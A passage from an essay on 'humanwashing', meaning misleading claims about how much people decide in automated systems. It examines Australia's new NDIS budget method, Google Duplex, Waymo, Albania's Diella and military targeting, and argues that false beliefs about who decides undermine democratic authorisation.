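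Others defend broader participation. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight sceptical arguments are plausible at first sight but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Some of the dispute with Himmelreich is over this definition, which determines whether a vote in parliament counts as democratic control or just as ordinary government.

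Automating some decisions should therefore require more specific authorisation than automating others. Under its general mandate, the Australian government could reasonably have let software check whether a disability claim arrived on time. But Parliament left it to a person to judge how many hours of care someone needs. If a minister wants software to decide that, a new Act should name the decision, and both houses should vote on the Act after seeing how the software performs.

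## How the human role is overstated or understated

A parliament can vote on a single, clearly named decision and still be wrong about who will make it. It may have heard a false statement, or a true but misleading one. The operator (the agency or company that runs the system) may have said nothing, or may not know how the system works.

Suppose software sets people's travel allowances and an official presses a button to release each payment. If the agency announces that officials set the allowances, that is false. If it announces that an official approves every allowance, that is true, but most people will assume the official could have approved a different sum. Australia's aged care minister gave a similar impression when he said the algorithm did not replace assessors' input. If the agency announces nothing, claimants who have always dealt with officials will probably assume officials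 still decide.

The agency may also be mistaken. Its managers may believe that officials check each sum, because the manual requires it, even though the officials stopped years ago. A manager who repeats the manual in parliament then says something false without lying, though she was careless not to find out. The agency may also have bought the software from a supplier that relies on remote workers without disclosing it.

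A single contrary fact can refute a false statement about the human role. A misleading statement is consistent with the facts, so a critic has to show what listeners would take it to mean and what the speaker left out. Telling deliberate silence from ignorance requires evidence of what the operator knew, which outsiders rarely see. A leak and several freedom of information requests have provided some of this evidence about Australia's disability budgets.

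### Disability budgets in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) gives each of the roughly 750,000 people in Australia's disability scheme a plan with a budget. Under the existing method, software drafts the plan, and a staff member can change it before approving it. In September 2025 the government announced a replacement called new framework planning. An assessor interviews the person, usually for one and a half to three hours, using a tool called I-CAN that measures how much support someone needs. The assessor also fills in a questionnaire about the person's home and circumstances. A calculation turns the results into a budget, and an official called a delegate approves the plan.

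*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons 2025, in the Guardian) describes a session on 13 November 2025 in which NDIA managers explained the new method to several hundred staff in Queensland. One member of staff said it wasn't clear who would decide a person's funding. A director answered that the software would provide a budget, whereas the existing tools recommend one. The delegate's only decision about the amount would be whether to accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new assessment.

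The agency told the Guardian, "It is not an automated system", and said trained and accredited assessors would carry out the assessments. A day later, according to *‘Nightmare scenario for disabled people’* (Lyons, 2025), a spokesperson again said the process was not automated and described the interview as a conversation. Both answers were about how the agency collects information, but the staff member had asked who decides the amount of money based on that information.

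The NDIA published its best-known assurance on 17 December, in *a new way of planning*: "Plans will always be approved by real people who are trained NDIS staff." Dubbo Photo News, a local newspaper covering a mother's petition for human oversight, observed that the agency did not elaborate. In a later notice, *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS*, the agency wrote that trained staff would "continue" to approve plans, "not automated systems". The word "continue" suggests that the staff's role would stay the same, but if the director was right, staff would no longer be able to change the budget of a plan they approve.

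Further down in the December notice, the agency explained that it must calculate each budget from the assessment report, using a method set out in rules. A reader who already knew about the staff briefing could infer from this that the delegate had no say over the amount, but other readers could reasonably think that the delegate used the method as a guide.

Two sets of internal documents became public in 2026. The NDIA's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) records that the agency released the first set, the slides and script for the staff briefing, in January. In the script, the NDIA's *New Framework Awareness Briefing*, presenters told staff that delegates would still play a "critical role". Their examples were setting the funding periods, choosing how the plan is managed, deciding how long it lasts and approving it, but not setting the amount of money. This doesn't prove that delegates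 can't change the amount, because the list may be incomplete and the director's remark was an answer to a question, not part of the script. But the omission fits what the director told staff.

The second set is speaking notes from late 2025, which the government released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026). The notes include the line "Every decision related to a participant's plan or funding is made by a person." This was a fair description of the existing method, in which staff could adjust the draft, but it would be false of the new method if nobody could adjust the amount.

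In another note, officials go through the Guardian's article point by point. Lyons had begun the article by reporting that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The officials quoted only the first half of that sentence, proposed to clarify that a delegate must approve every plan, and did not respond to the second half. They also rejected the claim that human involvement would fall dramatically, arguing that assessors would spend more time with people than staff do now. That may be true, but time spent in an interview doesn't show how much power anyone has over the budget.

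After repeated questions from senators at a hearing in early December 2025, a deputy chief executive of the agency confirmed that people would no longer be able to appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal against their total funding, according to CathNews's summary of a Guardian report. The tribunal, which could previously change a plan itself, would instead be able to order a new assessment. In the year to June 2025 it had received 7,132 new cases about the agency's decisions, and the decision changed in 73 per cent of them, or about 5,200. Under the new method, neither the delegate nor the tribunal would be able to correct an amount directly. The UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* concluded that the computer would have the final say.

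That conclusion is right about the calculation, but it leaves out the assessor. Suppose a man's mother lifts him out of bed every morning and has just injured her back. An assessor who asks about this and records it may raise his budget. If the assessor misses it, a delegate who notices can ask for another assessment. Both have some influence on his case, so the process as a whole is not fully automated. But if the assessor records the injury correctly and the formula still allows too little money for a paid carer, a second assessment would give the same result, and no official could add the difference.

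On the available evidence, the agency's December assurance was therefore true but misleading. People would be involved, but the agency offered the delegate's approval as the reassurance when most of the human influence lay in the interview. It made this worse by not saying whether delegates can change the amount, when one sentence would have cleared up the confusion. The claim that the system "is not automated" is defensible as a description of the whole process but false as a description of how the new method sets the amount.

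The agency may well not have known what its final formula would be, which may explain some of this. Presenters warned staff in November that much of the process was still being designed, and the government had not finished the rules. abilityNEWS, a disability newsletter, cites a March 2026 Crikey report that senior technology staff at the agency had described the policy design as in chaos. But a director had given staff a clear answer about the delegate's powers a month before the public assurance, and if the agency's leaders thought the matter was still open, they could have said so.

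People told the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) that they still did not understand how the rules would decide funding or how the budget system would use I-CAN scores. Disability organisations had already asked the agency to disclose how much human oversight there was, in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*. In March 2026, Libby Coker, a government MP, presented a parliamentary committee's call for the agency to explain clearly how the tool would affect budgets and to show people a draft of their plan before finalising it. Later that year, abilityNEWS was still asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether a delegate can increase a budget that the model generates.

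The agency had planned to start in mid-2026. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, adults will now move to the new plans between April 2027 and the end of 2030. The government therefore still has time to explain the delegate's role accurately, or to give delegates the power that many people probably think they have.

### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of reassurance after "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks.

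The phrase "human in the loop" is arguably misleading, partly because it has two meanings. Engineers first used it for machines under remote control. Sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to the machine, so information and control form an actual loop. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed, like a colleague copied into an email. An agency that promises a human in the loop can leave the public imagining that a person controls the system, when that person is little more than kept informed.

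Wilson and colleagues also question whether a human presence is reassuring even when the person has some influence. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating things. So if the public is told only that a person takes part, it learns little about how good the decisions are.

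They advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports it. They suspect humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. This is a sensible starting point, but a lack of evidence can have other causes. An operator may never have measured what its reviewers contribute, and an outsider may not have access to the results. It would be fairer to accuse only operators that use a person's presence to reassure people when they know the person can do little or haven't tried to find out.

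By that standard, the Australian agency's assurance about approval comes close to humanwashing. The agency answered a worry about computer-generated budgets by pointing to the delegate, who could not change them, according to the agency's own director. Its statements about the assessors are different because the assessors do affect the outcome, even if the agency was vague about how.

### Understated human involvement

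Companies often have the opposite reason to mislead, because they want their technology to look more capable than it is. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine, had a human player hidden inside. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe several modern equivalents. In 2017, for example, customers of Expensify, an app that turns photographed receipts into expense reports, learned that people the company had hired through an online marketplace were reading some of the receipts. The customers were dismayed because receipts can contain private information, which they had been willing to show to software but not to strangers.

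Google's Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make bookings, misled people into both overestimating and underestimating the human role. In a 2018 demonstration, it booked a haircut in a voice with realistic pauses and "mm-hmm"s, and the person who answered had no way of knowing that the caller was a machine. After criticism, Google announced that Duplex would identify itself. In 2019, Google told the New York Times that people had started about 25 per cent of the calls and had stepped in during about 15 per cent of those that began automatically.

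These percentages have different bases, so they can't be added. Of 100 calls, a person started 25. Of the other 75, a person stepped into about 11. People took part in about 36 calls, and the software completed about 64 alone. A customer who thought Duplex made every call itself would have been wrong about more than a third of them. Software has since become far better at conversation, so the figures are now only of historical interest, but customers could make the same mistake about any new service.

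American prosecutors have described a much larger discrepancy at Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025 they charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. The indictment is not a court's finding, but if its accusations are accurate, Saniger made plainly false statements and knew they were false.

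Driverless taxis are a less clear example. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the staff who remotely assist its cars are based in the Philippines. The company later told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo says the staff answer queries from a car when it encounters something unusual, and that the car continues to drive itself.

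There are about 43 cars for each member of staff, so the staff could not be steering the whole fleet the way remote workers guided the Kiwibot delivery robots. But they could still be helping often. If a request takes 30 seconds and staff spend half their time answering requests, 70 people could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each car. To know how much staff influence the journeys, the public would need to know the actual number of requests and what the answers change.

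Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance before the hearing. The hearing revealed where the staff were and, indirectly, how many there were. Passengers who believed that nobody ever helped the car had probably inferred this from the empty driver's seat and the word "driverless". The understatement came mainly from Waymo's silence about details, and partly from passengers' own assumptions.

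### Two cases that outsiders cannot settle

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for awarding public contracts. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step and that this would make them completely free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Formally, Rama himself was responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight.

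Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the title of minister about who awards a contract. If Diella ranked the bids and officials always signed for the top one, their signatures would overstate their role. The title would understate the officials' role if they chose the winners and Diella only announced them. That arrangement would especially suit an official who wanted to favour a friend's company, because the public would believe that no official had been involved. Diella might also do no more than check that bidders had sent the right documents, in which case the public would be debating a machine's role in government that hardly existed. To find out which of these was happening, outsiders would need records of individual tenders that show what the system proposed, who could change it and how often they did.

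Graver uncertainty surrounds the American use of AI to select targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reported that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

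Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

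Amodei's two statements are compatible. He could know the general rule that a person must approve each strike without knowing what happened in this one. But a final human decision can mean that an officer studied recent images and considered the alternatives, or that an officer accepted a proposal from a long list. His statement about the rule has the same weakness as the Australian assurance about approval, because it identifies the last person in the process but not what that person could see or change. As a supplier, Anthropic may not know, but the military ran the operation and is in a much better position to find out.

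The pace of the strikes doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. If 50 officers each worked for 12 hours, they would have 36 minutes for each target, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they had, or whether they could tell that information about the school was out of date.

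The explanations in the press, more than one of which could be true, would also imply different things about the human role. If officers approved the target because they trusted the software, they were less involved than the phrase "final decision" suggests. If someone warned them and they went ahead anyway, they had real influence and used it badly, and blaming AI would understate their part. If the error was in a database that people had failed to update, the decisive human failure may have come before anyone used the software.

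### Why operators misstate the human role

Laws that cover only "solely" automated decisions give operators a reason to point to a person in the process, though courts and regulators increasingly ask whether that person influences the decision. Wilson and colleagues give another example, the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so it gave companies a reason to say their systems had a human in the loop without being more specific.

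Limits on legal authority can have the same effect as legal duties. Australia's 2026 law on automating the disability scheme does not so far list the new budget method among the provisions that a computer may apply, so the agency has a legal reason to keep an official's approval as the last step, whether or not the official can change the amount.

Operators also want the public to feel comfortable. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect agencies and companies to keep up an appearance of human involvement because its absence will alienate some users. They illustrate this with a possibly untrue story about American cake mix. In the story, the first mixes needed only water and sold poorly, so the manufacturer made bakers add fresh eggs, which let them feel that they had really baked the cake. In Australia, "automated" reminds people of Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme, which gives ministers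 an obvious reason to emphasise human involvement. Critics called the new disability method "robo-planning", and the government's speaking notes describe comparisons with Robodebt as wrong and unhelpful.

Elsewhere, the public may trust machines more than officials. Rama's promise of tenders without corruption appealed to Albanians because they had reason to distrust the people who awarded them. Where officials have a reputation for taking bribes, a government gains by exaggerating the machine's role.

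Investors, too, usually reward a company for appearing more automated than it is. If a shopping service needs another worker for every few hundred orders, its costs rise with its sales, while software can handle many more orders at little extra cost. Developers may also expect to replace the hidden workers soon. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe this as using people as a bridge to full automation. This can be honest if the company tells investors and customers about it. Researchers have long run similar experiments, in which a person secretly does the work of a machine that hasn't been built yet, to learn how people would use it.

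Blame gives operators reasons to overstate or understate the human role. Wagner and Green both warned that a nominal reviewer can end up answering for a machine's mistakes. At the Australian staff briefing, a manager told delegates they would need to be able to say that, "as the funding authority", they were happy to sign off a plan. An official who signs on those terms takes responsibility for an amount she could not have changed. A company whose human moderators make poor decisions is tempted to understate their role. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that users who think software moderates a platform will direct their anger at automation, even when people made the mistake and better software might have prevented it.

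Having one of these motives does not prove that an operator meant to mislead. The Australian agency may have wanted to calm frightened people, its lawyers may have regarded approval as the decision, or the officials who wrote the notice may not have attended the briefing. But in each case the operator had something to gain from the less accurate description, so its account of how much people decide is weak evidence unless someone else can check it.

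## How a false belief about who decides defeats the choice

When an agency gives a false account of who decides, voters can approve or reject an arrangement that doesn't exist. Suppose they approve a benefits system because they believe an official will weigh each claim, when the official can only sign what software has worked out. It seems natural to say that these voters made a bad choice. But they never considered the system they now live under, so they have not made a choice about it at all. The argument for this is:

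1. Choosing whether to automate a domain means choosing between arrangements that differ in who decides individual cases.
2. Who decides matters to whether people approve of an arrangement.
3. People with a false picture of who decides give credit or blame to the wrong arrangement.
4. Their approval or refusal therefore doesn't apply to the arrangement that exists.

If the argument works, a public that was wrong about who would decide has not chosen the arrangement, however good or bad it is. A parliament that adopts software because it is cheap, knowing that it makes twice as many mistakes as officials, has chosen badly, and critics have to persuade it to change its mind. But if parliament was wrong about who would decide, the government still has to put the question to it, and can't tell critics that parliament has already answered.

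The first premise follows from what automation is. A proposal to automate changes who decides, and it usually also affects speed, cost and accuracy. Many voters may care more about those effects, but they still need to know which two arrangements they are comparing.

### Whether people care who decides

AI developers behave as if people care about human oversight. Wilson and colleagues describe promising it as one of the most popular answers developers give to public concerns. But developers could be wrong about what people care about, so experiments provide better evidence.

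An early experiment kept the result the same and changed only who produced it. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020) showed 572 members of a volunteer panel the same pie chart of the European Union's annual budget. Some read that politicians had made the decision, some that an algorithm would make it alone, and some that politicians would pass an algorithm's suggestions. Acceptance of the budget was about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale among people told that the algorithm would decide alone than among those told that politicians had decided. People also thought the algorithm less likely to achieve the budget's goals.

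When politicians approved the algorithm's suggestions, people thought citizens would have less say but accepted the budget as readily as when politicians decided without the algorithm. A government could therefore benefit a lot from giving humans a nominal role. People might accept the budget less readily if they knew that politicians approved every suggestion unread, but those who didn't know would still credit the politicians with the decision.

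The panel was not representative of the public, and it answered before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment also concerned a single large political decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied decisions about individuals, using answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Each description was randomly chosen to show people doing the work, AI doing it quickly and well, or AI doing it quickly and well but with a serious drawback. The drawback was that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could understand them.

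When AI was described without a drawback, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions also rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description included a drawback, trust was lower than it was for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

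The rise in trust is weak evidence of how people feel about who decides, because the descriptions also differed in other ways. They presented the officials as slow and sometimes careless, and the AI as fast and cheap, so people may have liked the speed. But speed can't easily explain why people felt less in control of a system that served them better. That result fits the premise that people care who decides, even when they welcome the improvement.

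One version of the tax and welfare descriptions comes close to describing nominal human involvement. Officially, a person had to approve every decision, but staff cuts had made most approvals a formality. The same text said that AI also handled the first appeal and that getting a human review was slow and difficult. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read about this drawback were less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision. The fall in trust may therefore be a reaction to the difficulty of appealing, the token approvals or both.

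Surveys suggest that people's attitudes to automation depend on the kind of decision. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support fell as human control fell, most sharply for uses that kill. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, although its average rating fell below 4 out of 7 only in Britain. The six uses also involved different tasks, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of human control. People may object more to destroying a unit than to suggesting an attack, whoever decides.

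*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks an AI agent could do for them. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. In their own words, many said they would let the agent do much of the work but wanted a person to supervise it or have the final say. The survey was about their own affairs, where they would keep control, and they might feel differently if an unknown official had control instead.

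Biały, Elliot and Meckin's *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), an earlier review of 251 studies, found a similar pattern across many fields. People tended to support AI they saw as adding to human abilities, and to be more sceptical of AI they thought would replace human judgement or threaten their rights.

General surveys about AI don't show whether people want software to decide individual cases. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found strong support for regulating AI. Overall, people preferred rules that put safety before innovation, and preferred governments to technology companies as regulators. But the survey had no question about who should decide a benefit claim or a bail application, so a minister could follow all of these preferences and still be wrong about what the public wants in such cases.

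None of these studies tested what happens when a claim about human review is false. They changed the description of how a decision is made and measured what people thought of that arrangement. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) did mislead its participants, American Facebook users who judged decisions about posts. It attributed the decisions to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and revealed only at the end that all of them were invented. But it compared the supposed deciders and did not test how people react to learning that a reviewer had no influence.

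A better test would give everyone the same account of a benefits system, with the same speed, cost and error rate. Half would read that an official can change any decision, and the other half that an official signs each decision but can't change it. The difference in approval would show how much the official's influence matters to people. The researchers could then tell the first group that the official never had that power and ask again whether they approve, to see whether people also react to having been misled.

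The existing evidence is still enough to support a modest version of the premise, that in the domain in question, enough people would give a different answer if they knew who decides. This doesn't require that people prefer human decisions, or that everyone cares. The premise is likely to be true for welfare and bail, but unlikely for sorting letters by postcode, where a false belief about who reads the addresses probably wouldn't harm the public's choice.

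### One complaint, six remedies

A false belief about who decides also leads people to the wrong remedy when something goes wrong. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish six situations in which the apparent human role differs from the actual one. In three of them, a machine decides while people seem to, and in the other three the reverse is true. The situations within each group differ in whether the ideal would be an openly automated system, an openly human one, or the existing mismatch.

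Suppose a woman complains that an agency cut her disability payment and ignored her letter describing her illness. The table shows her complaint in each of the six situations.

| Who decides now | What would be ideal | What to do about the ignored letter |
|---|---|---|
| Software, but officials seem to | Software decides openly | Tell claimants that software decides, and make it take account of letters |
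| Software, but officials seem to | Officials decide openly | Give officials the power and time to act on letters |
| Software, but officials seem to | Software decides and seems human | Keep the personal tone of the replies, and make the software take account of letters |
| Officials, but software seems to | Software decides openly | Develop software that can assess letters, and check the officials' work until it is ready |
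| Officials, but software seems to | Officials decide openly | Tell claimants who reads their letters, and give those officials more time |
| Officials, but software seems to | Officials decide unseen | Keep the officials anonymous, and train them better |

A public that is wrong about who decides will look for the wrong remedy. If it wrongly believes officials decide, it may pay for training and more staff, though the people it trains have no power to act on a letter. If it wrongly believes software decides, it may demand a new program when the problem is that staff it doesn't know about have 30 seconds to read each letter.

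Learning who decides reduces the six possibilities to three. The public then has to settle what it wants, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues stress is a political question that may have no single right answer. Two citizens who know that software cut the payment can disagree about whether it should have. One will want an honest label and better software, and the other will want an official to decide. They can't have that argument while both believe that an official decides now.

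The remedies also differ in cost. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves changes only how they appear and is fairly cheap to obey, while a ban on some kinds of automated phone call changes who does the calling and makes marketing much more expensive. Putting officials back in charge of benefits would be more like the ban. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that restoring human judgement goes against the financial interests of whoever automated the system, and that people who agree on restoring it may disagree about where in the process to put it and whose judgement it should be.

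Hidden human work can also introduce errors. In 2018, the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative organisation, found widespread errors in records of campaign donations to US Senate candidates. People working for the company Captricity had mislabelled images before a computer processed them. A fully automated process might be best for such records, but until one works, the public has an interest in knowing what adjustments people are making out of sight.

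For content moderation, it may be better to make decisions openly human. People who object to a decision about their posts usually want to know what sort of person made it and who is responsible, but they can't ask if the decision appears automated. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues struggled to find any case where hidden human judgement would be ideal. Their closest comparisons were firing squads, in which nobody knows who fired the fatal shot, and court judgments that don't name the judge who wrote them. In both cases, everybody knows that a person acted, just not which one.

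### A vote that changes nothing

At a hypothetical agency, software decides all 50,000 benefit claims each year, and officials sign the results without being able to change them. The software gets 4 per cent of claims wrong, or 2,000 a year. The public believes that officials decide, so newspapers run stories about careless officials. A campaign proposes to let software take over and promises to halve the errors. In a referendum, 58 per cent vote for automation.

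| | What voters believe | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the vote** | Officials decide and get 2,000 claims wrong | Software decides and gets 2,000 claims wrong |
| **After the vote** | Software decides and gets 1,000 claims wrong | The same software decides and gets 2,000 claims wrong |

The agency carries out the result of the vote by abolishing the signatures. If each signature took a minute, this saves 833 hours a year, about half of one person's job. Nothing else changes for claimants. The software had made all 2,000 of the errors that voters thought were a reason to replace officials with it.

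If 58 per cent had voted against automation because they trusted officials, the agency would have kept the signatures, but the software would still have made the decisions. The referendum therefore let voters choose whether officials would continue to sign, but not who would decide.

The voters who said yes did get software that decides openly, but they wanted it as an improvement on officials, and nobody knew how well officials would do. The agency could have let voters compare the two arrangements by first giving officials real authority over 5,000 claims. The software would be expected to get 200 of those wrong. If officials got 125 wrong, many of the same voters would have had a reason to vote no. If officials got 350 wrong, the case for software would have been stronger than the campaign knew.

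A similar mistake can happen when people secretly do the work. Suppose a town's automated system for parking appeals is wrong in only 4 per cent of cases, so the town votes to use it for housing applications too. The software alone would be wrong in 12 per cent of parking appeals, but hidden staff correct most of its mistakes. If the town buys the software without the staff, it has no reason to expect equally good results. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe this danger as being misled about automation's promise. They also fear that, where people only seem to be in charge, a sense of familiarity will lead the public to accept automation passively.

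### What a public authorises

A vote can permit an agency to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as stopping a stranger's income. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) compares this permission with consent. If someone doesn't know what she is consenting to, it is doubtful that she has permitted it. Lazar holds that the same is true of a public that authorises people to use power in secret.

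In Lazar's example, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer chooses them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop. He can't show that he has any authority, so his order gives her no more reason to obey than a stranger's would. The residents failed to give the constables authority because they did it in secret.

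The signing official in the benefits system has the opposite problem. She can prove that the agency appointed her, but she doesn't decide the claims. Lazar wants an audit trail that connects each decision with whoever made it, then with the body that authorised them, and so on back to the public. Here the trail would lead to the official, who is properly authorised, and would miss the software and the people who set its rules.

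Something similar has happened with copyright. Governments worldwide have left much of its enforcement to online platforms, which generally can't be held liable for pirated material if they promptly block it. The platforms' algorithms therefore remove too much. Lazar objects that the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation, and that people can't discover this without an explanation of how material gets removed.

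Lazar holds that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the person whose case they decide. Suppose software gives a man the exact payment he is owed, but the agency had no authority to let it decide. He may have little to complain about, but other citizens do have a complaint, because they share a right to determine who exercises power over them and how. The community's claim to an explanation is separate from each claimant's demand for reasons she can understand. An agency could send every claimant a clear and accurate letter explaining the decision while the public remained wrong about who had made it.

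To meet this duty, the agency has to be able to explain its decisions when people ask, but it needn't volunteer an explanation of every one. Explaining how the system works as a whole may often be enough. The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the right people are using the power in the right way, which doesn't require her to follow the mathematics of a machine-learning model. For the benefits system, it could begin: "Software decides every claim. An official signs the result but cannot change it."

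The comparison with consent has limits, because some false beliefs don't undermine consent. A patient who agrees to a hip operation has consented to it even if she was wrong about the brand of thread the surgeon would use. But if she agreed only because a particular surgeon would operate, and a trainee did it instead, she has not consented to what happened. Likewise, a mistake about who decides claims undermines people's choice if it affected their answer, but not otherwise.

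Whether a false belief changes the result of a vote also depends on the size of the majority. Suppose 55 per cent of voters approve a system because they believe that officials decide. If one in 50 of those supporters would have voted against it had they known the truth, support would have been 53.9 per cent and the system would still have won. If one in five would have done so, support would have been 44 per cent and it would have lost. Nobody can be sure which is right without correcting the mistake and asking again. Even in the first case, the evidence shows only that the public would have agreed, not that it did. Similarly, if someone takes a neighbour's car without asking, she has less reason to be angry if she would have lent it, but she still has not agreed to lend it.

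Votes also differ from private consent because many other people rely on them. Courts generally treat a statute as valid even if a minister misdescribed it to parliament, and it would be unfair to make claimants return payments because voters had misunderstood the system. A vote by misled voters may therefore still give an agency the legal power to automate. But it doesn't entitle the agency to say the public has chosen automation, and it gives the government a reason to hold another vote soon.

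### If only results matter

People care about results, but they also care about who decides. In the pilot for *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, people's judgements depended significantly on whether they agreed with the outcome. But Starke and Lünich found that people were less willing to accept an identical budget when an algorithm alone had decided it. That finding is evidence against one reply to the whole argument, which is that people want the right payment on time and don't care who works it out.

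Even a voter who cared only about results would need to know who decides, because she can't improve results without knowing what produces them. In the benefits referendum, she would have voted to replace officials because of the errors, and so left in place the software that was making them.

Lazar considers a version of this objection from medicine, that most patients would take a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that this is reasonable in medicine because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Government decisions often don't meet these conditions. Nobody can check a prediction about a defendant who stays in jail, and an agency under pressure to save money doesn't want quite the same thing as a claimant.

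Lazar adds that people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because they are entitled to govern themselves. This won't persuade someone who cares only about results. But where results are hard to measure, she has to judge them partly by how the agency reaches them, so she still needs an accurate account of that process. Where an independent body measures the results and voters want nothing else, as may be true of sorting letters, her objection succeeds and the false belief is harmless.

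### Voters who pay no attention

Most voters will never read a benefits agency's notices. Nobody thinks voters' ignorance invalidates parliament's laws on pensions or fishing quotas, so it may seem unreasonable to set a higher standard for automation.

Lazar's standard requires only that a reasonably competent citizen could find out who decides, not that everyone knows. This standard therefore treats ignorance differently from deception. A voter who ignores fishing quotas relies on journalists, opposition politicians and fishermen to look into them and protest if something is wrong. When an agency gives a false account of who decides, it misleads these people too, so the voter can no longer rely on them. Those who read the agency's assurances may even be more confident of the false account than those who read nothing.

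Inattention also does not mean indifference. Wuttke and colleagues had participants spend at least 30 seconds on each description, and a few paragraphs about tax returns or bail changed their answers considerably. Many had probably never thought about how a tax office checks a return, but they had views once they did.

Opinions that change so quickly may be shallow, and a few paragraphs on the other side might change them back. That is a good reason to let people hear both sides before a vote, but it doesn't allow a government to assume that they would approve of something it hasn't told them about. Wuttke and colleagues expect approval to change over time. They fear a "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for AI, and people learn its drawbacks only after the state has come to rely on it. A false account of human review could make this more likely by delaying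 when people find out.

### Telling representatives in confidence

A government could explain the system truthfully to members of parliament in private, as some governments do with the work of their intelligence services. The people who vote on the law would then know who decides, and voters elected them to handle matters the public can't follow in detail.

This answers part of the argument, because parliament's vote would be informed. But voters couldn't hold their representatives to account for it. Someone who objects to software deciding benefit claims wouldn't know that her own representative had voted for it, so she would have no reason to vote for someone else. Lazar argues that authorisation has to be public partly so that people can tell whether it is still in force and withdraw it. Claimants would also waste effort trying to persuade officials who had no power to help them, and the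 members of parliament who knew this could not say so.

Some details need to be secret. A tax office can't publish the patterns that make it investigate a return, because cheats would avoid them. Lazar discusses a related worry, that search engines and online markets may work properly only if businesses don't know exactly how they operate. But the tax office can reveal who selects returns for investigation without revealing the patterns. A cheat who learns that software selects them still doesn't know which patterns to avoid. Parliament can therefore vote in public on whether software should select returns, and hear about the patterns in private.

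Defence is harder, because an enemy might learn something useful from knowing which weapons fire without human approval. Even so, parliament could openly decide whether its forces may have such weapons, and for what purposes, without revealing where they are. The public would then have chosen a rule, though it couldn't check that the forces were obeying it. A confidential briefing is useful for that check, but it can't replace the public rule.

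### Kind pretences

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues themselves describe a false appearance that may be worth keeping. A robot that looks after ill or elderly people might comfort them more if its care felt human. A public choice that required everyone to know at every moment whether they were dealing with a machine would rule out this comfort, even for people who wanted it.

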